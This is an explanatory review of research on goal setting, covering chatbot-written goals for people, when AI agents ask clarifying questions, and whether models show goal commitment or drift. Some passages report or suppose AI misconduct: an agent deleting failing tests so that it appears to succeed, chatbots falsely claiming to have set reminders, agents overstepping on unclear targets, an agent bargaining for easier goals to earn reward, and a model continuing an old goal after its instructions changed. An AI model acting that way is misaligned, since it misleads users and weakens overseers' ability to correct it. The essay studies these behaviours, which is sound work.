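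The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots. The simplest worked like a form, giving two fixed messages of advice and collecting the answers. Another guided people through the advice in scripted steps, without a language model. The other three added GPT-4o to these steps. One suggested examples tailored to the person's goal. Another gave feedback by asking about anything missing, such as a date, before moving on. The last did both.

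The table gives average scores. Coders rated how specific the goals were and how good the plans were, each from 0 to 4. Participants rated their own commitment from 1 to 5 and their intention to act on a longer scale.

| Chatbot | Specificity | Quality of plan | Commitment | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
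| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Guidance improved both goals and plans, and feedback improved them considerably more. Adding only suggestions to the guidance brought no further improvement. But people who had only filled in the form were the most committed and the most likely to say they would act.

The paper gives two figures for the loss of commitment between the form and the full chatbot. The main text reports a non-significant loss of 0.10 points (p = .127), while an appendix reports a loss of 0.24 points (p = .005). The appendix is probably right, because the group averages differ by 0.26 points. That difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly a third of the loss that Chi's team found when the model both chose and wrote the goals.

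More than half of the drop also appeared with the scripted chatbot, which used no language model. The difference between that group and the form group is small enough to be due to chance. If the difference is real, some of the drop comes from being taken through a goal step by step, and a person using a checklist might cause it too.

With the full chatbot, people also felt more as though they were dealing with another person, and those who felt this were more committed. The researchers estimated that this feeling raised commitment by 0.08 points, while everything else about the chatbot lowered it by 0.32.

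### The researchers' doubts

Schimpf and colleagues suspected that their design had caused some of the loss of commitment, because they had asked people to name a goal immediately, without helping them choose a good one. Someone who says "run a marathon" and then has to set a date and a finishing time may realise that she never wanted to run one. Her lower commitment would then be a more accurate judgment, and it might save her months of training for the wrong goal.

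They also thought that making a goal specific might draw attention to the effort it requires. Their data give this explanation little support. People who used the full chatbot rated their goals as somewhat less difficult than people who used the form (3.44 against 3.75), and the groups did not differ in how attainable they thought their goals were. Perhaps the questions made the goals smaller instead. "Write a novel" is vague but exciting, and somebody may care less about "write 300 words every weekday until March".

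They also suggested that the more elaborate chatbots may have left people with less autonomy. They acknowledged that the high ratings in every group might reflect a ceiling effect or a wish to make a good impression. They measured commitment only once, right after the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether better plans would eventually have made up for it.

### Not writing the goal, or not wanting it

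People's commitment to a goal written by a chatbot could be low because they didn't write it themselves, because it doesn't fit what they want, or because nobody explained it. All three were true of the goals the model wrote in Chi's experiment, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The main difficulty is that the reflection asked about the past year and not about the future. Suppose a nurse writes that night shifts exhausted her and that she enjoyed seeing her sister. The model might reasonably propose a fixed bedtime and a weekly phone call, when she wants to leave nursing. She could not correct the draft, because the software checked every word she retyped. The experiment therefore removed both her authorship of the goal and her influence over it, except through what she happened to mention in the reflection.

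The importance ratings suggest that poor fit was at least part of the problem. People rated the statement "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want" an average of 1.4 points lower for the model's goals.

Chi and colleagues instead give ownership the central role. In their statistical analysis, ownership accounted for at least 84 per cent of the difference in commitment, importance and self-efficacy, and for 32 per cent of the difference in action. Goal quality accounted for none of the difference in commitment, importance or self-efficacy. But they measured ownership by asking people whether they felt a personal connection to their goals, and someone with an unwanted goal would probably say no. Low ownership may have reduced commitment, or both may have been low because people didn't want the goals. Measuring ownership before people acted doesn't settle this, because the goals already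 either suited them or didn't.

*A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which predates chatbots of this kind, tested an app that chose among goals people had written themselves. Users entered at least five goals, with milestones and estimates of each goal's value and the hours it would take. An algorithm then recommended which goal some users should work on first, while others got a random recommendation from their list. A third group named their most important goal without using the app.

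People rated their motivation at a median of 8 out of 10 for a goal they had picked, 6.3 for the algorithm's pick and 6 for a random one. They planned to spend eight hours in the next week on a goal they had picked and two on the algorithm's. So writing a goal is not enough to make someone want to pursue it first. This result also doesn't show whether people were less motivated because they lost the choice or because the goal suited them less. The algorithm favoured goals that people could finish quickly, and a random pick from five goals will usually be less attractive than the person's favourite.

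These are the differences between the three designs:

| Experiment | Who chose the goal | Who wrote it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals from a reflection | Language model | Language model | Commitment 1.19 standard deviations lower than for own goals |
| Five chatbots | The person | The person, with prompting | Commitment about 0.4 standard deviations lower with the full chatbot than with a form |
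| Recommended goals | Algorithm, from the person's list | The person | Median motivation 6.3, against 8 for a goal the person picked |

The missing combination is a goal that the person chooses and the model writes. Testing it would best isolate the effect of authorship. A researcher could ask all participants for three aims, have the model word them for half the participants, and check that the goals stayed equally difficult. If commitment was still lower in that half, the likely cause would be that they hadn't written the goals themselves.

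None of the three tested the effect of explaining a goal. The model could easily add a sentence of explanation to each goal, such as "you wrote that you were happiest in the weeks when you walked to work". Li and Butler found that reasons help most with assigned goals, which gives some reason to expect a benefit. The third joint experiment gives less reason to expect one, because explaining a goal did not seem to help students who already had their own goal in mind, and most adults have some idea of what they want from the coming year.

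### Working out a goal together

A later trial came closer to joint goal setting. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults, mostly in the UK and the United States, to one of three ways of setting career goals. Some entered three goals with no help. Others first answered written questions about their work and priorities. The rest worked out their goals with Leon, a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in conversations that averaged 22 minutes and 49 messages.

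The chatbot, Leon, was instructed to follow what people cared about, even outside their careers. About 40 per cent of the goals in the Leon group had nothing to do with work, compared with 13 per cent among people who had no help and 11 per cent among those who answered the questions. People who used Leon therefore kept a good deal of influence over their goals, which were also more specific.

Commitment did not differ significantly between the three groups at the start or two weeks later. With about 107 people per group in the analysis, the trial had a good chance of detecting a drop in commitment of 0.4 standard deviations, as in the five-chatbot experiment, but it could have missed a smaller one. Over the two weeks, people who talked to Leon made 0.33 standard deviations more progress than people without help, but not significantly more than people who answered the written questions.

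Leon's clearest advantage over the questions was that people felt more accountable. They agreed more strongly, for example, that the system would hold them accountable for achieving their goal. Feeling accountable could keep people working out of compliance without making them more committed to the goal. Two weeks is too short to show whether the effect would last once people stopped expecting Leon to check on them.

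The trial compared joint goals with goals people set alone, so it doesn't repeat Latham and Erez's comparison between joint and assigned goals. To repeat that comparison, Leon would also have had to give some people finished goals.

The study by Chi's team also doesn't show whether people would commit to goals drafted by a chatbot if they could edit them. The team recommends that people write the first draft and let the model suggest revisions, but it did not test this, and it calls whether shared authorship preserves ownership an open question. The evidence it cites comes from other kinds of writing. For example, a 2025 study by Joshi and Vogel found that people felt more ownership of stories written with AI when they had given the model longer instructions.

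Letting people freely edit the goals a chatbot wrote for them would restore both authorship and influence, since they could reword a goal or replace running with swimming. To find out which matters, a researcher could let one group change only the wording of the chatbot's goals and let another choose three finished goals from a list of ten.

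## AI agents that ask questions before they start

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. A person who gives it a task assigns it a goal, and the task is often underspecified, meaning the instruction leaves out information needed to do what the person wants. Someone who asks for "last quarter's sales report" may mean the calendar quarter or her company's fiscal quarter. The agent can guess, ask her which she means, or draft a plan that names a quarter and wait for her approval.

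A wrong guess wastes work, but every question interrupts somebody, and an agent that asks about everything saves its user very little.

### When a question is worth asking

Researchers usually treat the choice as a problem about the value of information, an idea from decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) turns it into a rule that an agent can follow:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of the question

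The agent drafts a few questions, estimates how much better it could act after each likely answer, and asks the question it expects to help most. It repeats this until it expects no question to help or reaches its question limit, and then starts work.

Suppose the agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that the user means the calendar quarter and a 40 per cent chance that she means the fiscal one. A report on the wrong quarter would waste 50 minutes of her time, and answering a question would take 5. If the agent guesses the calendar quarter, her expected loss is 0.4 × 50, or 20 minutes, so asking saves her 15 minutes on average. The agent should guess only if it is more than 90 per cent sure, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 minutes is an expected loss of 5 minutes, the same time she would spend answering the question.

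The less likely reading can be the better guess. If a fiscal report takes only 10 minutes to convert to calendar quarters, guessing "fiscal" is wrong 60% of the time but loses only 6 minutes on average (0.6 × 10). Asking a question would then save only one minute.

A question is also less useful if the user may not know the answer. With the original figures, if there is an 80 per cent chance that she doesn't know which quarter her boss wants, the expected benefit falls from 20 minutes to 4, which is less than the time the question takes. Unnecessary questions can also do harm. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on software tasks, warns that they add irrelevant material to the text the agent works from, which offsets what it learns.

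The arithmetic is easy once the agent has the right probabilities. But an agent that is wrongly 99 per cent sure that "quarter" means the calendar quarter will calculate an expected loss of half a minute and start without asking.

### Looking for the answer first

Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself, perhaps in last year's reports. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an agent can search, ask, or carry on with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. The model has a separate penalty for delay, for searching, for interrupting the person, and for the time she spends answering.

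Every failed search makes it less likely that the answer is on file, so at some point the agent does better to ask than to search again. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is on file, and each search finds a filed answer half the time, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. After one failure, the chance for the next search falls to 21 per cent, and after two it falls to 14 per cent.

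An agent can have reason to ask sooner when it has other work to do, because it can continue that work while the person answers. Searching for the answer would interrupt the work.

The decision becomes harder when several agents share one person, because one agent's question may delay another agent that needs her more. Wang and colleagues showed that no ranking of questions based on each task separately is always best. In synthetic tests, their method of coordinating the agents had an average cost 18 to 31 per cent lower than three common rules for when to ask. But their model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed, so the reduction could be smaller in an office.

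### Drafting a plan for approval

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, both have a planning mode. In this mode, according to *SpecBench* (2026), the developer and the agent work out the specification together before the agent changes any code. *Magentic-UI* (2025) argues for plans that users can edit, because such plans can reveal a misunderstanding early and let users add their own knowledge of how to do the task.

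An agent has to know what it is unsure about to ask a good question. A plan can expose an assumption that the agent never noticed making. Suppose the agent also assumes that the sales report should be in dollars, and there is a 20 per cent chance that this is wrong and will lose another 50 minutes. Asking about the quarter takes 5 minutes, and the currency assumption adds an expected loss of 10 minutes, for a total of 15.

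A plan that states both the quarter and the currency might take 3 minutes to read. Without the plan, the two assumptions would waste an expected 30 minutes. If the user catches four mistakes in five, the expected waste falls to 6 minutes, for a total of 9 with the reading time. If she skims the plan and catches only one in five, the total is 27 minutes, and the agent would have done better to ask its one question.

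*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a user study of spreadsheet agents, used a good way of comparing these methods. The researchers recorded whether each of the user's requirements came up unprompted, in reply to a question, after they saw a plan, or only after the agent had edited the workbook. Neither the questions nor the plan had brought out the requirements in the last group.

### Whether agents notice what is missing

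*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of whether agents notice missing details. The researchers took 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents, and had a language model shorten the descriptions, leaving out important details. Another model played the user and answered only from the full description.

In one experiment, each agent received either a full or a shortened description and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers also varied how strongly they encouraged questions, from telling the agent it could ask if anything was unclear to telling it that questions were critical to success. The table gives the percentage of shortened descriptions that the agent failed to ask about and the percentage of full descriptions that it asked about needlessly.

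| Model | Mild encouragement: failed to ask | Mild: asked needlessly | Strong encouragement: failed to ask | Strong: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date. They still show that a model can ask often without recognising when information is missing. Strong encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing, while Qwen never asked.

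In another experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask questions, and the agents then reached between 54 per cent (Llama) and 89 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4) of their own success rate with full descriptions. These percentages don't measure how much of the lost success the questions recovered. Suppose an agent solves 50 problems with full descriptions, 28 with shortened ones and 40 after asking. It has reached 80 per cent of its success with full descriptions but recovered only 12 of the 22 problems it had lost, or 55 per cent.

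The usefulness of the questions varied too. Claude Sonnet 4 learned almost as much from four questions per problem as Qwen did from six, because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that a user probably wouldn't know. A real user might also have been less patient than the simulated one. And some models may have seen the problems during training, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledged, and so could have filled in missing details from memory.

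Two other tests from 2025 are also mainly of historical interest. *QuestBench* only required models to identify the one question that would make a problem solvable, without any conversation with a user. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly in 91 to 98 per cent of simple maths problems, but in only 50 per cent of logic problems and 42 per cent of planning problems. In *UserBench*, which used a simulated user, many models, including GPT-4o, guessed early instead of finding out what the user preferred.

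A newer benchmark suggests that deciding when to ask questions was still a serious weakness of AI agents in early 2026. According to *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading agents completed 75 to 89 per cent of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask for it. That drop is far larger than the one in the *Ambig-SWE* experiment with compulsory questions. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that agents are better at using answers than at recognising when they need them.

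Under the decision rule, an agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that agents behave this way. It covers 69 families of tasks that involve running software systems, and five widely used set-ups, including Claude Code and Codex. When agents acted on the wrong target, it was usually because the instruction had left the target unclear. Signs that a mistake could do wide damage had only a weak effect on how often agents overstepped.

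Agents seem to respond when told how disruptive an interruption would be. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 65 per cent of the checkpoints in its tasks when its instructions described the user as a supervisor, and 56 per cent when they described a busy executive. But its gain per question was nearly 50 per cent higher with the executive, presumably because it saved its questions for the missing information that mattered.

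### When an answer comes too late

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing information from tasks and supplying it at a set point, whether or not the agent would have asked for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks in which agents use software tools. "Goal" marks tasks that left out what the agent had to produce, and "input" marks tasks that left out which data to use.

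| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned the goal early did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but an agent that learned it 30 per cent of the way through lost most of the benefit. This makes sense, because nearly everything an agent does depends on what it is trying to produce. But the samples were small. The goal column covers 18 combinations of task and model, so the fall from 78 to 50 per cent is a difference of five combinations.

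Gulati and colleagues also conclude that agents do worse when they get an answer after the midpoint of a task than when they get none, but their results don't support this as a general rule. On a set of code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal 90 per cent of the way through succeeded 71 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for agents that never learned it.

They then let three models ask a simulated user questions whenever they liked, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. Every task in this test had something missing, so asking in half of them is not obviously too much, though Gulati's team calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". GPT-5.2 succeeded less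 often than Claude (3 per cent of sessions against 11), but the two models differ in many ways besides their questions.

### What happens with real users

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead draws on about 500,000 Claude Code sessions with real users. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

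Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Only 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People's interruptions were to supply missing technical context or make a correction in 32 per cent of cases, so the agent had probably sometimes gone ahead when it should have asked.

The data can't show how often that happened, or how much the questions improved success. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions. It also acknowledges that features such as planning mode may affect how often Claude asks. Claude classified the reasons itself, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions to check its classifications.

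New users let Claude Code run without approving each action about 20 per cent of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. But if people come to approve plans as readily as they approve actions, they will catch fewer mistakes at the planning stage.

### Training that discourages questions

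Models may guess partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *CollabLLM* that this method mostly rewards each reply by itself. A question completes none of the task, so people may rate it below a confident answer that rests on a wrong assumption.

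Suppose a rater gives the sales report 10 points if it covers the right quarter and 2 if it covers the wrong one, and gives a question 4 points. If the calendar quarter is right 60% of the time, guessing it earns an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points, so training favours guessing. Now suppose the rater waits until the user has the right report, then starts from 10 points and takes off 1 if the user had to answer a question or 5 if the user had to correct a wrong report. Asking earns 9 points and guessing averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so training favours asking.

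In outline, Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by simulating the next few turns after each possible reply, with another model playing the user. They scored each conversation on whether it achieved the user's goal, how engaging it was and how much the user had to read. In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one that also removed common words, which the user had not requested, while the retrained model first asked what the user wanted. The question scored lower than the original reply on immediate helpfulness but higher when the score covered the next two or three turns.

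On a separate test, the retrained model asked for clarification on about 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent, and on about 28 per cent of clear ones, up from 10 per cent. It had become better at telling the two apart, but also more likely to ask in general.

In a study of 201 people writing documents, those who used the retrained model took about 10 per cent less time than those who used the original and rated their documents more highly. Instructing the original model to ask more questions worked less well. People took longer with that version, and one complained that it asked the same things "over and over".

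In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tied the reward more closely to what the questions uncover. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a model question a simulated user who knew the missing details. The model then wrote its own description and was rewarded for the share of missing details it included. The model tried each case 32 times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above average. Easily guessed details appeared in most attempts and so earned little credit, so most of the credit went to good questions.

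When the model could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 78 per cent of the details after training, compared with 28 per cent before. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14 per cent both before and after training, so its questions had improved rather than its guesses.

The researchers then tested the model with 76 people who tried to get an image generator to reproduce photographs. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished about a minute and a half sooner. Their final descriptions also improved on their original requests by about twice as much. However, the questions were longer, and people read and wrote more words in total.

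This is good evidence that training can improve the questions themselves, but it doesn't show that the model learned when to ask, because it asked something at every turn until the person wanted to stop. In simulations where the trained models could decide when to stop, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The participants also had the photograph in front of them throughout, whereas someone who wants a sales report may only work out what she needs while answering.

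### Having a say in the goal

Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that answering an agent's questions gives users more authorship of the result. That is plausible, although they didn't measure whether users felt the result was theirs. The participation they have in mind is the user's. The agent asks, the user decides, and the agent carries out the decision. In the terms of the Latham–Erez dispute, the user has assigned a goal and then clarified it. The exchange can have the same informational benefits as consultation between people, but it gives the agent no more say in the goal.

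Claude Code often goes a little further by offering a choice between approaches, but this choice is mostly about how to do the task. In 1994, Latham, Winters and Locke distinguished having a say in the method from having a say in the goal. An agent that drafts a plan has, at most, a say in the method.

An agent that asks questions would come closer to participating in goal setting if it could also propose a different target or scope. Suppose a user tells an agent to move 400 customer records to a new database by noon, and the agent finds that 60 of them contain two conflicting addresses. The agent could ask a clarifying question, such as which address to keep, or it could propose moving 340 records by noon and leaving 60 for someone to check. If the user agrees to the proposal, the agent has helped to change the goal, much as the frame makers might have done by persuading their manager to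 lower her target. If the user never accepts such proposals, the agent has no real say, even if the software invites them.

None of these experiments gave agents that kind of influence. To test its effect, a developer would have to hold difficulty constant. The developer could let one agent negotiate the target of 340, then assign the same target to another agent and give it everything the first had learned about the addresses. A difference in their work would then come from the negotiation rather than the information, though this would not settle whether to call it a difference in commitment.

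Agents with this influence might use it to get easier goals. In the fourth joint experiment, discussion groups that were free to refuse a hard goal settled on an easier one. An agent has a reason to do the same if its developer rewards it for meeting whatever target it agrees with the user. Rewarding progress towards the original 400 records would remove that incentive, but it would also penalise the agent for sensibly proposing to leave out the 60.

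## Whether a language model can be committed to an assigned goal

Researchers need a way to tell whether an agent is committed to a goal before they can test whether negotiating the goal makes it more committed. With people, they mostly ask, since most people can say how determined they are. A language model can also write that it is fully determined, but it learned to write from text in which people say such things, so researchers have to rely more on what it does.

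### Signs of commitment in a model

The definition of goal commitment suggests several signs to look for, but each could have another cause:

| Sign | Possible test | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence under difficulty | Make the agent's first attempts fail | Repeating the same action without noticing that it failed |
| Resistance to switching | Offer a rival goal partway through | Overlooking the offer, or continuing the pattern of earlier steps |
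| Effort that varies with the goal | Raise the target and measure how long the agent works | Following the number in the prompt, or a setting the developer chose |
| Self-report | Ask the agent how committed it is | Imitating the way people answer |

Suppose a developer tells an agent to make 40 failing software tests pass, and the last nine prove hard. An agent that behaves like a committed person tries other approaches and, if they all fail, reports that it fixed 31. Another agent stops at 31 and calls the job finished, or deletes the nine remaining tests so that none fail, which lowers the goal while seeming to reach it. This difference in behavior would distinguish useful agents from useless ones, but the persistent agent might only be following a standing instruction never to stop early.

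Effort is harder to interpret. Harder goals raise people's output mainly when people are committed to them, but higher output from an agent given targets of 8, 12 and 16 class schedules wouldn't by itself show commitment, because a model that simply does what the prompt says would also write 16 when asked for 16. A better test would set a target the agent can't be sure of reaching, such as finding 16 errors in a contract, and measure how long it keeps looking. The researcher would also have to hold the model's settings constant, because a higher "effort" setting makes Claude think more whatever the task, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting best practices*.

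### The fishing nets

The most direct comparison of people and models is about switching goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (March 2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues gave five models a game that psychologists had designed to study how long people stick with a goal.

The player has to fill as many fishing nets as possible. Each net holds only one kind of animal, and the player chooses crabs, octopuses or fish. On every turn the game offers different numbers of each animal, and the player accepts one offer. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, but taking a different one empties the net first. The offers change gradually and sometimes jump, so switching is often the better choice.

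For example, suppose a net holds 20 animals and already has 8 crabs in it. If the game keeps offering one crab or five fish per turn, the player needs 12 more turns to fill the net with crabs, but only four to discard them and fill it with fish. With crabs still at one per turn, switching is faster whenever the game offers more than about 1.7 fish per turn.

Molinaro and her colleagues calculated how much a player would gain by switching at each point in the game. They then estimated an indifference point, the gain at which a player is equally likely to switch or carry on. A perfect player has an indifference point of 0. A higher value means persisting for too long, and a negative value means giving up too soon. They ran each model 40 times and compared the results with those of healthy people in the original study:

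| | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people |

People persisted for too long, a tendency known as the sunk cost fallacy. Gemini and Qwen did so to a similar degree, and GPT-5 did so significantly more. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. The test statistics imply that every Claude run filled fewer nets than the least successful person did.

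These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Gemini's resemblance to people may also be misleading, because the original data were public and could have been in its training material.

Claude's result looks like extreme commitment to the animal it chose, crabs, rather than to the goal the researchers had assigned, which was to fill nets. Players were free to choose an animal, but only as a means to that goal. Claude filled fewer nets because it refused to give up its crabs. A model committed to the assigned goal would have switched animals much more often.

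It is also unclear whether Claude was committed even to the crabs. A committed person and someone who has failed to update would both pass up a better offer, but only the committed person considers it first, and a large enough offer can usually tempt them. Claude hardly responded to the offers, which fits a failure to update better than a strong preference for finishing what it had started.

The main experiment in the same paper offers a clearer way to tell the two apart. Players chose which of six potions to brew and then guessed the ingredients. A determined player whose first recipe fails tries the same potion again with different ingredients. GPT-5.4, playing through a web browser, chose the same potion as on the previous turn 84 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people. But it also tended to repeat the same ingredients whether or not they had worked, and repeating a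 recipe that has just failed doesn't show determination to brew the potion. It succeeded in 27 per cent of its attempts, against 40 per cent for people.

### Drift over long tasks

The opposite problem is goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from the goal it was given. *Technical Report* (2025) introduced a way to measure drift in simulated stock trading, over transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process). All the agents it evaluated drifted to some extent under prolonged pressure.

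Newer models resist that pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit for an imaginary fund, while news items and messages from stakeholders urged them to reduce emissions instead. The drift score was the share of the budget in green stocks rather than profitable ones, so an agent with 20 per cent of its money in green stocks scored 0.2. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near zero.

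Then the researchers gave each model a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had allowed to drift, along with the record of GPT-4o-mini's decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the messages, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

The likely explanation is that language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them. A model can resist people arguing for another goal and still adopt that goal after reading a record in which someone has already adopted it. This matters because agents increasingly take over unfinished work from each other.

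A model can depart from a goal without losing commitment to it. When Menon and colleagues stated more explicitly that the agent had to use its whole budget, including money already in stocks, GPT-5-mini went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently. It had probably misread an underspecified task, and a clarifying question could also have fixed the problem.

In another test, agents had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then return to maximising profit. Most of the newer models correctly identified when to change. But when they took over this task from GPT-4o-mini after the change was due, many pursued the profit goal only in part, even though they had identified it. They put new money into profitable stocks without selling the green ones.

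The researchers also tested what happens when a developer replaces the goal. After the agent had traded for profit for 15 steps, they edited the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the transcript) to tell it to minimise emissions instead. They left the earlier trades in place and did not announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept trading for profit, while the version that reasons before acting usually switched.

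This supports the idea that Claude's persistence with the fishing nets was a failure to update. If it had kept to the old goal out of commitment, there is no obvious reason why a little reasoning would have changed that. Reasoning presumably made it more likely to notice that the instructions and the earlier trades no longer matched. Running the fishing game with Claude's reasoning switched on and off would test this directly.

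When the system prompt set one goal and a user's message immediately set the opposite one, standard Claude mostly followed the user. The same model also ignored 30 steps of pressure and missed a silent change to its instructions. Neither strong nor weak commitment easily explains all three results.

More persistence isn't always better, because an agent that nothing can move from its goal may also resist correction by the people responsible for it, as Menon and colleagues point out. A useful agent keeps to its assigned goal despite distractions but gives it up when the person who assigned it changes it.

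### Telling an agent to commit

If a model's behavior depends so heavily on the text before it, a developer might try telling it to commit. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (June 2026), Mehta and Datta tested this on Llama 3.1 70B, using 100 questions that the agent answered by searching for documents. The agent attempted each question ten times under each of three conditions.

After its third step, the agent received no extra text, an instruction to "commit to a specific reasoning strategy", or a filler instruction of the same length to continue as normal. The comparison with filler is valuable because any added text can change what a model does, regardless of its content.

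The researchers measured how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same question, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. An agent that averages ten steps with a standard deviation of one has a coefficient of 0.1.

| | No added text | Filler | Instruction to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
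| Correct answers | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

Behavior varied 28 per cent less with the instruction to commit than with filler, but only 15 per cent less than with no added text, and the latter difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Slightly more than half of the gap between the instruction and the filler is due to variation being higher with filler than with no added text. The filler told the agent to work at its own pace and proceed however seemed most appropriate, which could have encouraged variety.

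The instruction showed no sign of improving accuracy. Accuracy had little room to improve, since 92 per cent of answers were already correct, but it tended to fall slightly on the questions where behavior became most uniform. The agent still gave wrong answers to the four questions it had consistently answered wrongly without added text. Mehta and Datta advise against general use of the instruction because it can reinforce a mistaken reading.

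The experiment also concerned commitment to a method, since the goal of answering the question stayed the same. In people, commitment to a method can conflict with commitment to a goal, because somebody determined to reach the goal will abandon a strategy that isn't working. The agent's instruction was not to change strategies or start over. Anthropic's guide suggests a similar instruction for a model that thinks too long, but adds an exception for new information that contradicts the model's reasoning. The exception makes the instruction safer, provided the model recognises such information.

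Mehta and Datta also looked for commitment inside the model. They compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, across runs of the same question. Runs with more similar states at the fourth step tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35), but this correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how similar the retrieved documents were. The states also looked much the same whether the agent was consistently right or consistently wrong. So far, hidden states have not resolved the difficulty of interpreting behavior.

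### Saying and doing

A more basic problem with self-report is that a chatbot may promise something its software has no way to do. For example, it may answer "I'll remind you tomorrow" although it will not run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment (*Empty Commitments*, October 2026). It has already failed when the chatbot makes it, whereas an observer has to wait to find out whether a person will break a promise by forgetting or changing her mind.

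Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for later action, such as reminding the user to pay the rent or reporting when a software build finished. Four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, first answered without tools or information about whether they would run again. They promised something impossible in 37 per cent of replies and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in another 9 per cent.

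That is a failure rate of 46 per cent, which is probably somewhat too high. Another model labelled the replies, and a check against human labels showed that it sometimes mistook an honest refusal for a promise. Allowing for all such errors, the researchers put the rate at no less than 31.5 per cent. Also, about half the requests came from hand-written templates, and models failed more often on those than on requests from existing collections of voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages.

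The larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies, mostly because it said plainly that it couldn't do what the user wanted. It also labelled the replies, including its own, so this figure needs an independent check.

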